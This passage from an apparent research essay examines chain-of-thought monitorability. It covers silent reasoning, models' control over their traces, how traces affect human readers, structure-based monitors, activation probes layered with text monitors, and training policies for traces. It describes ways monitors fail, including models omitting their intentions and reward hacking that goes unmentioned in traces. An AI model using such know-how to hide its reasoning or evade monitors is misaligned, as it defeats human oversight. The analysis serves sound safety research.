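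Lowering perplexity is a central aim of training a base model, so developers can't easily avoid this effect while making models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the relationship and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. It also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses some of its layers several times before writing each token. Such a design would allow longer chains of unwritten steps than an ordinary transformer, which has a fixed number of layers.

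The evidence on how well models can control their reasoning traces is less settled. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at it. In two families of open models, OpenAI found that the ability rose somewhat with model size but fell quickly with more post-training. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it, so the effect may depend on the kind of training. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its traces better than any newer model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't yet exist.

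Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that traces will become less useful to monitors as models become more intelligent. The measures have an important gap, because a model that can reason silently may still write down its intentions, and a model with poor control over its traces may never mention a shortcut, like the one in Google's training run.

### What traces do to human readers

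People also read traces, although they have less time than a program. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 participants ten reasoning problems like those in the entrance test for American law schools. One group saw only a language model's answers, another saw the full trace before each answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace next to the answer.

The summaries made people trust the model more and enjoy using it more, but people performed no better with them than with answers alone. People who saw full traces from a verbose open model did worse than those who saw only answers. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that it is better to think of traces as part of the user interface than as a way to see how the model works.

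Participants in all three groups substantially overestimated how well they had done, and neither kind of trace corrected this. In a further analysis, people who found the interaction more pleasant overestimated themselves more, but people who trusted the model more did not. This would fit a known tendency to judge easily read material more favourably. However, the researchers didn't experimentally vary how pleasant the interaction was, so people may have enjoyed it more because they thought they were doing well.

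The form of a tidy trace seems to reassure readers, as we would expect from the learned-genre explanation. The study's participants were trying to solve problems with a model's help, so it didn't test trained reviewers' ability to detect misconduct. Its results still suggest that developers shouldn't treat users' confidence as evidence that a trace has helped them catch errors. Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for their own reasoning before they see the model's, which would at least give them something to compare it with.

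### Monitors that use the structure of a trace

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why monitoring can fail. The trace may lack the information needed to predict the model's behaviour, it may contain that information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear trace. A better monitor can't make up for information missing from the trace. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the process into a chain of five conditions, with an indicator for each, and recommends looking for the earliest condition that has failed.

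A monitor could still get more from a trace by examining how its steps connect. It might check whether each conclusion depends on earlier steps, whether an expression of doubt leads to a recalculation, and whether the trace's proportions are normal for this model on this kind of task. If the cinema trace had gone straight from the plan to "The answer is 159 seats", the missing multiplication would show that the text doesn't explain the answer.

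*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* offers a simple version of this. It has a language model score traces for legibility, or how easy they are to follow, and coverage, or how much of the reasoning behind the answer they contain. Scoring a sample of traces takes little work. Mapping every step and link takes more, because a language model has to label each trace and developers have to remeasure what is normal for every new model and type of task. Labelling errors, especially in the links, add to the work.

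The main objection to monitoring a model by the structure of its reasoning is that a model can learn the structure without the substance, as Valmeekam and colleagues' small maze model did. Most of the research on structure is also about mistakes rather than misconduct. A model might write a coherent trace while competently doing something it shouldn't, and a chaotic trace might only mean that the model is honestly struggling. On hard problems, reflection is almost no help even in judging whether an answer is correct.

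Structure therefore seems more useful for deciding how far to rely on a trace than for deciding whether the model has misbehaved. A developer can treat a low coverage score as a sign that a monitor has too little to read, but the model may have left out its reasons even when the score is high.

### Probes alongside the text

Probes read a model's activations, so they can detect information that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI already combines them with monitors that read text. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. The later layers are a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and a human response.

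The order makes sense because misconduct is rare and a probe takes little compute. Suppose 100 of a million interactions involve misconduct, and a probe catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, far too many for people to investigate. If a second monitor that reads the text keeps 90% of the correct alarms and dismisses 98% of the false ones, people are left with about 86 correct alarms and 200 false ones. But the system now misses 14 cases instead of 5, and some of the additional misses will be cases where the text looked innocent. A developer could send the probe's most confident alarms directly to people, but they would then have more false alarms to investigate.

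Running a probe takes little compute, but developing one is harder. Researchers need access to the model's activations, which outsiders lack for most commercial models. They also need examples of the misconduct they want to detect, and they have to train and test the probe again for each new model. If they collect those examples by looking for traces that admit to misconduct, the probe may learn to detect the admission instead of the misconduct, and miss the same cases that a monitor reading the text would miss.

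A more basic objection is that the probe may go off when a model has just read about fraud but isn't planning any, because the model's activations may still represent fraud. Probes may also fail on unfamiliar material, as Boppana and colleagues' probe for gpt-oss-120b often did on graduate-level science questions.

An alarm that goes off whenever a probe disagrees with the written reasoning would mostly find performative reasoning on easy questions, not deception. A better alarm would go off only when they disagree about something that matters for safety, such as whether the model expects its action to break a rule.

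### Leaving traces free of style pressure

Google's training run gives developers a reason not to reward or penalise the content of traces. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has reaffirmed its commitment not to apply direct optimisation pressure to the traces of its most capable reasoning models. This policy needs no new technology. It also protects the other responses, because any monitor that reads text depends on what the text contains.

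A developer who strictly avoids supervising the reasoning gives up some control, and can't use rewards to make traces shorter, keep them in one language (as DeepSeek did), or remove offensive passages. Showing users the raw traces also becomes riskier. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend this, because public traces could create strong pressure to make them look safe. They also think it plausible that supervising the reasoning could make models reason more safely, in which case a firm rule against it would exclude something valuable.

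The main objection to the policy is that it isn't enough. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes the trace and the answer, so training the answer to look good can affect the trace too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several threats, along with grading that accidentally includes the trace. It also finds that traces can become less monitorable when rewards fail to capture what the developer wants.

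If developers stop shaping reasoning traces now, they will keep whatever conventions the models have already learned from example traces and from one another. Those conventions may include mentioning a shortcut before taking it, which is worth preserving, but they may also include checks that do nothing.

Anwar and colleagues propose the opposite policy, which is to train traces to be informative. They add a stage of training that rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output. For a prompt $X$, a trace $C$ and an output $Y$, the standard measure of this is the conditional mutual information,

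$$I(C;Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If a reader who sees only the prompt thinks a harmful output is as likely as a harmless one, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If each trace leaves the reader 90% sure of one or the other, 0.47 bits remain, so the traces provide 0.53 bits. The reward doesn't need a monitor or examples labelled as harmful, and so doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

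Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, for example through training against a monitor or training to shorten the traces. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, both probes and monitors that read text became better at predicting unsafe responses. They say further work is needed to show how well these gains hold up under more training and attempts at evasion, especially as models get better at reasoning without writing it down.

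A trace can also reveal the output without revealing its cause. If a model writes "I'll choose Jupiter" and then compares the planets, a reader can predict the answer from the first sentence, but the comparison may have had no effect on it. Anwar and colleagues report that traces became more relevant to the final answer after training, which suggests that the method does more than produce early announcements. An early announcement would still help catch misconduct, but it might explain why the model acted as it did no better than a trace without one.

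Under both policies, developers need to measure monitorability regularly, because they can damage traces without meaning to. Korbak and colleagues suggest that if monitorability falls during training, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. This could lose some of the ability gained since then. Noticing the fall in a run like Google's requires checking the solutions as well as the traces, since words about hacking become rarer whether the model has stopped hacking or only stopped mentioning it.
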